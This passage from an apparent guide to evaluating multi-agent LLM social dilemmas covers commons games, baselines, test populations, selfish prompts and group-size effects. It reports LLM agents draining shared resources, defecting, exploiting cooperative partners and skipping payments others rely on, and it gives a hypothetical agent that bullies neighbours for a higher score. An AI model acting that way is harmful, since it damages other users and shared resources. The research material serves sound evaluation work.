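welfare efficiency = (total welfare − floor) / (social optimum − floor)

The choice of floor matters most for bad results. Willis and colleagues use the lowest total the players can reach as the floor. In their commons game, each player can harvest moderately or heavily but cannot stop, so the lowest total comes from emptying the stock in the first round. The equivalent floor in the fishery is 100 tons. An evaluator could just as well choose 0, the catch if nobody fishes.

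| Population | Total catch | Floor of 100 | Floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 600 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Early overfishers | 300 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Greedy | 160 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Immediate exhaustion | 100 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never fish | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |

The restrained group scores almost the same either way, but the greedy group's score more than doubles. The greedy group scores 0.27 on GovSim's efficiency measure, which divides by 600. Suppose one laboratory reports 0.25 for its agents with a floor of 0, and another reports 0.20 with a floor of 100. The second laboratory's score is lower, but its agents landed 210 tons, compared with about 160 for the first's. If laboratories publish the raw total, the floor and the optimum, readers can convert one score into the other.

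Setting the floor at the lowest possible total welfare can mislead when comparing different games. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy the assistants that earn the most. In groups of 64, welfare efficiency ended at 4 per cent in a public goods game and 23 per cent in a collective-risk game. In the first game, total welfare is lowest when nobody contributes. In the second, it is lowest when 31 players contribute, one short of the threshold of 32, because their contributions gain nothing. By the published formulas, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes to the second game scores 31/127, or 24 per cent. The 23 per cent result is therefore no better than if nobody had contributed, even though it is almost six times the score in the public goods game.

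### The world without agents, human groups and random play

To find out whether agents caused harm, the evaluator has to assume what their principals would have done without them. If nobody would have fished, the stock would have stayed at 100 tons and any catch would look like damage. If five human crews would have landed 70 tons each, the restrained agents add 250 tons to the year's catch and the greedy ones reduce it by 190. In the timetable example, the users of the 100 assistants would still need timetables. If each made 10 requests a day by hand, they would add 1,000 requests to the 2,000 from people without assistants, and the service would refuse none of them. Against that baseline, the eager assistants caused all 1,500 refusals.

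An equilibrium is a poor substitute for this baseline. The GPT-5.2 sellers charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 calculated from a formula. If human sellers in that market would have charged 1.85, replacing them with agents made buyers better off. For a deployed system, the evaluator may have records from before the agents were introduced, though other things will have changed since then.

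Human groups show how well people do under the same rules, which may be poorly. The conditions have to match closely. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people overused a resource more when they were unsure of its size or differed from one another. Their own energy simulation had neither complication, so comparing its results with those studies would make the models look better than they should. The comparison should also cover several settings. Huynh and colleagues note that human groups in the collective-risk game reach the target mostly when the risk is high. An evaluator who tested only high risk would find that the models and the people behaved alike, and would miss that most of the models contribute just as much when the risk is low.

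Random play is the simplest baseline, and it sometimes outperforms trained agents. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, agents at the worst stage of training collected less than half as much as when they moved at random. But the result can depend on the range of random actions, which the evaluator has to choose. If each of five fishing agents requests a random amount between 0 and 10 tons a month, the stock always refills, and the group lands 300 tons a year on average. If the range is 0 to 100, the five requests exceed the whole stock in 119 of 120 cases, so the fish are usually gone in month 1. The cautious GPT-4o agents in the reproduction of GovSim landed 71 tons each, only slightly more than the 60 tons each from random play in the safe range, although they had to find that range themselves.

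### The energy reserve under scarcity

The energy-reserve experiment compares its results with both an optimum and an equilibrium. Four copies of one model drew on a shared reserve for 24 rounds to cover a combined shortfall of 11 kilowatt-hours a night. The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and started at 30, the level at which it refilled fastest. Each agent decided how much daytime surplus to store or contribute, how much to request at night, and how much of its flexible demand (3 of its 10 kilowatt-hours) to switch off. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

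The experiment used demand levels of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the most the reserve could replace in a round. Two further settings repeated the 1.2 ratio, one with more reasoning effort and the other with a fast-refilling reserve and higher demand. Each of the three models had ten runs in each of the six settings, for a total of 180 runs. The table gives the average shortfall below the reserve's most productive level.

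| Demand relative to peak replacement | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |
| 1.2, fast refill | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

The first two rows matter as much as the rest because they show that the agents had no general tendency to drain the reserve, since the prompt and available actions were the same throughout. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger shortfall than every run at 1.0.

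More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose shortfall shrank by more than three quarters. The small increases for GPT and Grok could easily be due to chance. Even with more reasoning, the average reserve fell below its most productive level for all three models.

The harms came late, mostly after the reserve had effectively run out. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of the 30 standard runs. Over a whole run, the groups took 16.8 to 39.7 kilowatt-hours from the grid, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 6.5 at a ratio of 1.0. The reserve also lost 4.9 to 7.2 of its 60 kilowatt-hours of capacity.

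### The planner and open access

To find out whether the agents could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner would do. They scored each user's round as

payoff = −(power from the outside grid + ½ × demand switched off)

The planner picks one policy for all four users. A policy consists of three fixed fractions: how much surplus to contribute, how much flexible demand to switch off and how much of the permitted amount to request. The researchers tried each fraction in steps of 0.05, which gives 9,261 combinations. In the standard calculation, the best policy had a shortfall of 0 in every setting.

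Rough arithmetic shows why. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve can replace 9.17 of the 11 kilowatt-hours, so the users have to cut their use by 1.83 in total, less than half a kilowatt-hour each. By the payoff formula, the group then loses about 0.9 a round. Once the reserve is empty, the users have to do without all 11 kilowatt-hours or buy them from the grid, and the group loses at least 5.5.

In the second calculation, *open access*, each user pursues only its own payoff. The program starts with a few candidate policies and finds a mixture of them that is stable when all four users draw from it. It then searches for a policy that would do better against that mixture, adds it to the candidates and repeats both steps. It stops when no policy it can find raises a user's payoff by more than about 5 per cent.

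Both calculations depend on how much the future counts. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a payoff for each round of delay. In the fishery, suppose there is no final month, and everyone keeps to 10 tons until somebody takes more, after which everyone requests everything. An agent that shows restraint expects

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

An agent that grabs gets 71.4 tons once. Restraint is worth 100 tons at γ = 0.90 but only 50 at γ = 0.80, and it is worth at least as much as grabbing if γ is at least 0.86. Equally selfish agents can therefore sustain the fishery at γ = 0.90 but not at 0.80.

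The energy reserve has a similar threshold. The table shows the shortfall that open access produces:

| Discount factor | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish users preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 but run it down at 0.90. All three models did worse than self-interest predicts at 0.95, but in the main series they did no worse than it predicts at 0.90. Grok came very close to the 0.90 baseline, with 0.576 against 0.582. The two baselines differ this much because discounting compounds. A payoff 12 rounds away keeps 28 per cent of its value at 0.90 and 54 per cent at 0.95, and most of the losses came after round 12.

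Neither value of γ follows from the agents' instructions, which told them to keep their supply going for as long as the run lasted. One way to choose is to read γ as the chance that the run continues for another round. The expected length is then 10 rounds at 0.90 and 20 at 0.95, and the real length was 24. That favours 0.95, but the agents didn't know the length and could reasonably have expected ten rounds. The finding that a planner could have avoided the depletion is much firmer, because it holds at both values in the main series.

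The open-access result has other weaknesses. Its users commit to fixed fractions, and in the fishery a similar restriction made restraint an equilibrium. Users who could adjust their requests each round might drain the reserve even at 0.95. The equilibrium is also approximate, and the search may have missed others in which the reserve collapses. Both calculations assume that the run never ends, but a planner who knew it would end after 24 rounds would draw down the reserve near the end.

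Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". They are describing the path of the reserve and draw no conclusion about the models' motives. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same path. The fast-refill setting gives another reason not to read 0.90 as the models' real level of patience, because open access at 0.90 gives a shortfall of 0.193 there and the models' shortfalls were more than three times as large.

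## Choosing the agents, instructions and mixtures to test

Each group in the energy-reserve experiment consisted of copies of one model. A real reserve would more likely serve agents from several companies, each following instructions written by its owner. Because an agent's result depends so much on the agents around it, the choice of test population can decide the outcome.

Evaluators can fill a test population in four main ways:

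| Design | Who is in the population | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of one model | Damage when everybody uses the same product | How the agent treats others, and how they treat it |
| Mixture of dispositions | One model under different instructions | How many selfish users a group can bear | Other developers' models |
| Focal and background populations | The agents under test, placed among others | Harm to the others, and exploitation by them | Changes in who uses what |
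| Imitation | Users who copy successful agents | A drift towards agents that leave everyone worse off | Reasons why users stay with what they have |

### Copies of one model

In *self-play*, every agent in the population is a copy of the same model. This design is easy to run, and the developer of a popular product needs it to test what happens if everyone uses that product.

The weakness of testing an agent only with copies of itself is that agents with very different rules can look identical. Suppose one fishing agent always takes 10 tons a month, while another takes 10 only until somebody exceeds that, and then requests all 100. In a group of five copies of either agent, each catches 120 tons in a year. If an outsider that takes 20 tons a month replaces one of the five, four agents of the first kind get 26.7 tons each and the outsider gets 53.3. Four of the second kind get 29 tons each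 and limit the outsider to 23.8, though the fish run out a month earlier.

Huynh and colleagues found the same weakness in their collective-risk game, where six players may lose their savings if their shared pool ends below 120 units. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite playing together reached the target every time, nearly always by contributing 2 units each per round. To test whether this reflected careful calculation or a fixed habit, the researchers grouped each of five models with five scripted partners. The models played the most profitable sequence in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 it happened to be the equal share of 20 units. When the partners never contributed, the models still contributed 8 to 20 units on average before the target was out of reach. Some of that may have been a sensible way to learn about the partners, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 12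 and 11 units after success had become impossible.

A different problem appeared in mixed groups, where one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents was enough to make the group miss the target in 19 of 30 games. When the pool entered the last round needing one equal share from each agent, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of cases. A group that aims for exactly 120 units misses the target if a single contribution of 2 units is missing. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contribute slightly more than they need to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent among them.

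*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. Larger models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with one another, but every pairing with one small model that tended to defect ended in mutual defection.

Self-play can also make agents look worse than they would in a mixed population. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model tend to settle on the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to act differently. Suppose 100 copies of one assistant each look for a quiet hour to call the timetable service. If they reason alike, they may all choose 3 a.m. and create the queue they were trying to avoid. Assistants from ten developers might choose different hours without coordinating.

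The result may also depend on whether the agents know they are interacting with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told models how similar their partners were. In a public goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 per cent, while Claude stopped cooperating altogether. If deployed agents won't know who their neighbours are, the test prompt shouldn't include that information.

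### Mixing selfish and cooperative instructions

Even if everyone uses the same model, they will not all ask it for the same thing. Willis and colleagues varied the request they gave to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe, in words, a strategy for a repeated game with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and then had the description turned into a short program. Prompts for the collective attitude used the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and those for the selfish attitude used "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

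A program takes very little compute to run, so Willis and colleagues could study groups of 4 to 256 players, and anyone can read the code before using it. But the players cannot talk, and a model that writes a plan in advance may behave differently from the same model deciding round by round. The researchers chose plans partly because earlier work had found that language models deciding one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying the model's last move.

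In each of the three games, n players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, and n_c is the number who cooperate.

In the *public goods game*, cooperators pay into a fund that grows by a factor k = 2 and is shared equally:

payoff = k × n_c / n, plus 1 for a defector

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting keeps its contribution of 1 but loses the k/n it would have got back, so it gains 1 − k/n. With k = 2, this gain nearly doubles from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.97 in a group of 64. The group as a whole loses k − 1 = 1 from each defection, whatever its size.

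In the *collective-risk game*, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group cooperates and nothing otherwise, and each defector receives 1 more.

The *commons game* has a stock S, which starts at 4n. A cooperator takes S/(2n) and a defector takes twice as much. If all cooperate, they take half the stock and the stock grows back, as in the fishery. If all defect, even once, they take the whole stock.

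| Game | Average payoff per round if all cooperate | If all defect | Best possible for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 2 | 1 | 2, when all cooperate |
| Collective risk | 2 | 1 | 2.5, when exactly half cooperate |
| Commons, over 20 rounds | 2 | 0.2 | 2.1, when all cooperate until the last round and then defect |

The researchers then varied the number of selfish programs in each group. Two of the programs they published, each the most typical of its kind for GPT-5.4 Mini in the public goods game, show why the intermediate mixtures matter. The "benevolent" program cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group cooperated in the round before. The "selfish" program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates once at least half its opponents have done so for two rounds without a decline, but it gives up for good after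 two rounds in a row in which fewer than half did. Following the code through 20 rounds in a group of four gives these results:

| Benevolent programs | Selfish programs | Share of moves that are cooperative | Payoff to each benevolent program | Payoff to each selfish program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 40 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 96% | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 93% | 37 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 19.5 | 20.5 |
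| 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 20 |

The group of four copes well with two selfish members but collapses with three. An evaluator who tested only the mixtures in the first and last rows would learn that instructions matter, but would miss this threshold.

Raising the share of cooperative instructions can lower welfare. In the collective-risk game, the group needs only half its members to cooperate, and each additional cooperator gives up 1 for no benefit. Universal cooperation in a group of 64 therefore reaches a welfare efficiency of only 75 per cent. In a February 2026 version of the study, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when about half the programs had collective instructions, and over-cooperation lowered their welfare as that share rose further. Over-cooperation was more extreme in the games that Huynh and colleagues ran. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both reached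 the target in every self-play game, but Grok's players kept contributing to a pool that was already full. Their expected payoff was 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini's, and counting only cooperative acts or successes would miss this loss.

In the February version, Willis and colleagues tested six models, including some much older ones, and concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. This claim should not be quoted as a current finding, because the later version omits it and compares only three recent models, which could not support it.

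### Melting Pot and its background populations

An agent may have to join a population that its developer did not build. To test how well it does this, an evaluator places a *focal population*, the agents under test, in a *background population* of other agents. The best-known test of this kind is Melting Pot, designed for agents that learn by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which introduced it, describes a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to drive well in both situations, among drivers they have never met.

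Melting Pot separates the physical environment, which it calls the substrate, from the other agents in it. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. The evaluators separately train background agents to behave in particular ways. In a game about a polluted river, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning. For the test, the evaluators fill some places with the developers' agents, called focal agents, and the rest with background agents they have never encountered. No agent learns during the test.

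When focal agents are in the majority, the scenario is in *resident mode*, which usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. When they are in the minority, it is in *visitor mode*, which can test whether a newcomer picks up local conventions. In a third mode, *universalization*, the evaluators draw one trained agent and fill every place with copies of it. This mode is the closest to self-play. It showed that some successful groups relied on a division of labour. In a game about running chemical reactions, one set of agents did well together but badly when every place held the same agent, because each had learned to do some of the jobs and rely on others for the rest.

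The primary score is the focal agents' average return:

focal score = (1/m) × Σ Rᵢ

Here m is the number of focal agents, Rᵢ is the return of agent i, and the sum leaves out the background agents. The evaluators rescale the result so that the worst agent tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, gives two reasons for choosing this measure. The first is that it is rigorous and easy to interpret, and it lets researchers compare training methods. The second is that it works in every game, whereas total return is always zero in a zero-sum game.

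They propose the average and the inequality of the background population's returns as secondary measures. A fall in the average could reveal harm that doesn't affect the focal agents, and might indicate how those agents would affect people.

The argument about zero-sum games is a sound reason not to add everyone's returns together, but it doesn't justify leaving the background agents' return out of the main result. A benchmark that covers both football-like contests and shared orchards needs one score that fits both, but an evaluator who studies a single fishery doesn't need a score that also works for contests.

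The fishery example shows how much the primary score can miss. Suppose one focal agent joins four background agents that normally take 10 tons each a month. In the second row of the table, the focal agent takes 30 tons, and the background agents protect the stock by cutting their catch to 5 tons each. In the third row, the focal agent takes 10 tons a month until month 12 and then requests all the remaining fish.

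| Focal agent | Focal return | Average background return | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Takes 30, and the others give way | 360 | 60 | 100 |
| Takes 10, then requests all 100 in month 12 | 181.4 | 117.1 | 0 |

The agent that bullies its neighbours scores three times as high as the considerate one. An evaluator can identify the bully from the background agents' return, but that return barely changes when an agent empties the water, so the evaluator also needs to measure the final stock.

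Melting Pot's results suggest that this conflict is common. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own return and others, called prosocial, on the whole group's return. The prosocial agents generally scored lower on the primary measure, partly because defectors could exploit them. But in the games that were not zero-sum, background agents earned more on average when playing with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were mostly games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn. Choosing agents by the primary score would therefore often have selected those that left the background agents with lower returns.

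The rescaling can also mislead. In the game Coins, the agent that moved at random did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. An evaluator should publish the unscaled returns of both populations.

The method should carry over to language models, and several of Melting Pot's creators co-wrote *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The hardest part is choosing a background that resembles the agents and people already using the resource. A focal agent that does well among four patient fishing programs may do badly among impatient ones, and a single background can't show which kind it will meet.

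### When users copy what works

All three designs so far hold the population fixed, but people switch to products that seem to work, and this can undo a good result. In the group with two benevolent and two selfish programs, the selfish ones earned 40 and the benevolent ones 37. If one user of a benevolent program notices this and switches to a selfish one, the group has three selfish programs, and everybody's payoff falls to about 20.

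Researchers had already studied selection among language-model agents in two-player games. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used strategies written as code, and *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) used populations that each contained a single model. Willis and colleagues extended this work to larger groups and mixed models by simulating 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' programs play four games in random groups. Users then compare payoffs and may adopt another user's model and attitude. A setting called selection strength determines how much payoffs affect this choice. When it is near zero, a user copies another with probability one half, regardless of either user's payoff. When it is high, even a small payoff difference makes copying almost certain.

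The table shows the final welfare efficiency. The weaker setting is a quarter of the main selection strength, and the stronger setting is four times the main strength.

| Simulation | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Commons, 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Commons, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Weaker selection | 71% | 67% | 83% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
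| Stronger selection | 49% | 56% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 8% |
| February version | 20% | 52% | 73% | 12% | 20% | 5% |

In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of moves that are cooperative, so only one move in 25 was cooperative in groups of 64. The payoff formula explains part of the difference between group sizes, since a defector gains almost twice as much in a group of 64 as in a group of four. Chance also helps small groups. Four users drawn at random will fairly often all be cooperative, while 64 almost never will, and the high payoffs in an all-cooperative group attract imitators.

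The low results for large groups are more robust. They hold at every selection strength and in the February version, which used different models and a different copying rule. They also barely changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. The public goods result for groups of four ranges from 20 to 71 per cent, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on any one figure.

The people with whom users compare themselves matter as well. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the payoffs from their mixed groups. One agent copies another with probability

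1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more the other earned and β is the selection strength. If the whole population is a single group of six, the agent that pays least always earns most, because all six share the same pool and the same risk. Imitation therefore favoured Qwen, which tends to skip the last payment. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the populations that imitation produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the researchers had picked a model at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, imitation instead favoured Gemini, which pays exactly its share, at moderate and high risk. The ranking was not stable under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the five models.

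Both simulations assume that users can see what others earn and switch freely. Willis and colleagues acknowledge leaving out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow the decline and might stop it. The simulations are more useful for identifying which populations are vulnerable to copying than for predicting whether or how fast real users will switch.

### Does a selfish prompt decide the result?

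A sceptic could say that these studies find selfish behaviour because researchers tell the models to be "selfish", so a model that defects may only be following instructions.

The prompt has a large effect. In one version of their game, Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded terms such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones. In another, they also told the model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows how much each player paid on average, out of 40 units.

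| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Neutral wording, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

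Neutral wording changed little. Stating a selfish goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying when there was nothing to protect, but at 90 per cent risk they and GPT still paid about 20 units each, which is best for the group. Qwen paid half that and never reached the target. The same selfish instruction led to different collective results with different models, so the test measured more than whether models follow instructions.

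Willis and colleagues give an even clearer example. With strong selection in the commons game, 87 per cent of the users in groups of 4 ended up with selfish Gemini programs, which cooperated when it benefited them, and welfare efficiency was 94 per cent. In groups of 64, selfish programs also took over, mostly those from GPT and Claude, and efficiency was 8 per cent.

A single word could still distort a result, so the researchers used four for each attitude. They checked whether the programs written for each word were more like those for the other three than those for the opposite attitude. The programs were, except for "collective" in the commons game, for which all three models wrote programs closer to the selfish ones. An evaluator who used only that word, as the February version did for its cooperative users, would have got a misleading picture of cooperative instructions.

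Other studies show that the story around a game affects behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a dilemma as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. This estimate uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new experiments. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* found that when prompts contained a pre-filled choice, the wording of that line affected behaviour more than the choice of model did. Models followed the default less when the wording merely permitted it than when the wording instructed them to follow it.

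The language of the prompt also affects agents' behaviour, though this effect is harder to isolate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a public goods game often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found large differences between languages, but its Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the objective differently from the rest, so language alone may not explain the differences.

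Framing does not always change the result. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reframes a public goods game as a community project. With the new wording, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.8 of 20 tokens instead of 18.7, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to defect. The reworded game was run only once, so this is weak evidence that wording is harmless.

One argument for testing selfish prompts is that users do give such instructions. A boat owner who tells an agent to catch as much as possible isn't trying to ruin the fishery, and probably hasn't thought about the other boats. Willis and colleagues consider such broad instructions realistic because people will not want to approve every step. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than measure it. Most users need not be selfish at the start of their simulation, since copying can spread selfish instructions later. A useful further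 test would be to start with 5 per cent selfish users and see whether their share grows.

There is also some evidence that delegation can help. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment on the collective-risk game in which people who delegated to artificial agents reached the target more often. People may therefore ask an agent to act differently from how they would act themselves, and this may sometimes improve the outcome.

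For the fishery, the evaluator could run the same populations under several instructions: a neutral description of the task, an owner's ordinary request for a large catch, and an explicit order to ignore everyone else. If one model preserves the stock under all three and another only under the neutral description, the difference is worth reporting. If the order of two models reverses whenever the wording changes, the evaluator has no basis for ranking them and should publish the results for each instruction instead of an average.

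## Choosing group size and analysing repeated runs

Every test of the fishery so far has used five agents. If a fishing agent sells well, hundreds of copies might fish the same waters, and repeatedly simulating that many language models may cost more than the evaluator can spend. The evaluator would then have to run smaller groups and judge what the results suggest about the large one.

### Adding agents to the fishery

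An evaluator who enlarges the group has to decide what else to enlarge with it. If a sixth restrained agent joins the original fishery, the monthly catch rises from 50 tons to 60 and the fish run out in month 3, as they did with the five greedy agents. This result reflects scarcity. To study group size by itself, the evaluator can keep the fishery at 20 tons of fish per agent. In the table, one agent takes 20 tons a month and all the others take 10.

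| Agents | Full stock (tons) | Monthly requests (tons) | Month in which the fish run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 3 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 510 | 6 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 5,010 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 50,010 | 13 |

A single large taker eventually ruins a fishery of any of these sizes, but each tenfold increase in size delays the collapse by three or four months. By the end of a 12-month test with 5,000 agents, every restrained agent would land its full 120 tons, but the stock would fall to 18,100 tons. Larger groups may therefore need longer tests.

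A fixed total stock suits agents that will all share one existing lake, while a stock that grows with the number of agents suits a service whose owner adds capacity for each new customer.

The arithmetic assumes that agents behave the same way in any group. Experiments with language models give reason for caution, because a larger group can produce a different collective result even when the agents are unchanged, and an agent may respond differently when it sees a larger group.

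### The naming game

In the naming game, two randomly chosen players each pick a word at the same time and score if the words match. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 100 points for a match and deducted 50 for a mismatch. An agent saw only its last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. Every population consisted of copies of one model: Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Llama 3.1 70B. The study used eleven pairs of words with social connotations, such as "man" and "woman", and ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times in groups of 24.

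They compared the word an agent tended to choose before it had any memories with the word whole groups settled on. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference, as when agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on it more often than their leaning alone would suggest. It also created preferences, as when agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled more often on "African". In other cases it reversed them, and agents that individually favoured "straight" agreed on "gay". The direction also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", groups of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although the individual preferences were nearly identical.

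Larger groups made the result more predictable. The table gives the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African", among those that reached consensus.

| Group size | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Two agents were enough for one word to always win when Llama groups chose between "short" and "tall", but QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so testing only groups of up to five would have led to the wrong prediction for larger ones. Some large Llama groups never settled on one word, for example when choosing between "old" and "young".

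To explain the large groups, Flint and colleagues wrote an equation for an infinitely large population:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term removes agents that leave state k, and the double sum adds those that enter it. The equation is deterministic. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead everyone to adopt either word. In a large group, these chance effects cancel out, and the agents' typical responses determine which word wins. Changing the group size can therefore change the outcome even when the individual agents stay the same.

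### The majority force

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia started each agent with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of every other agent's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory or reward, and they were not told to agree.

Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed one curve:

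P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The researchers call β the *majority force*. Suppose 60 per cent of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. At β = 2, it does so 69 per cent of the time, so the majority grows. When β is below 1, the majority shrinks towards an even split.

A growing majority may still not become unanimous, because agents occasionally choose the other option even when everyone around them agrees. The probability of such a choice is about e^(−2β), or 1.8 per cent at β = 2. At that value, a group of 30 has on average about half a dissenter at any moment, and a group of 1,000 has about 18. The expected number stays below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, where N is the group size, and the researchers use this as their threshold for quick, full consensus.

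The majority force also weakened in larger groups for most models, so groups beyond a certain size failed to agree in a reasonable time. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested. The results for the largest groups come from very few runs. The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) bases the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to agree on five runs at most group sizes, three at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

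These models are also old. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement and found no limit on group size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-chat. But Itkin counts a group as reaching consensus whenever β stays above 1, and DeepSeek's β was about 1.9 at every size. Under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter rule, DeepSeek groups would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents, although about 97 per cent of a larger group would still agree. An evaluator who reports that consensus fails at some size has to state how much agreement counts as consensus.

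The reason for the weakening is unsettled. Itkin attributes it to difficulty in reading long lists, because GPT-4o's majority force stopped declining when the prompt included the count for each option. But when Itkin asked GPT-4o directly which option was more common, it could tell at any group size. This fits the preprint's view that the weakening comes from the social setting of the prompt. The preprint found no major decline in simple counting tasks. Under either explanation, a small change in what agents see can change the limit a lot.

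### Agreement and harm

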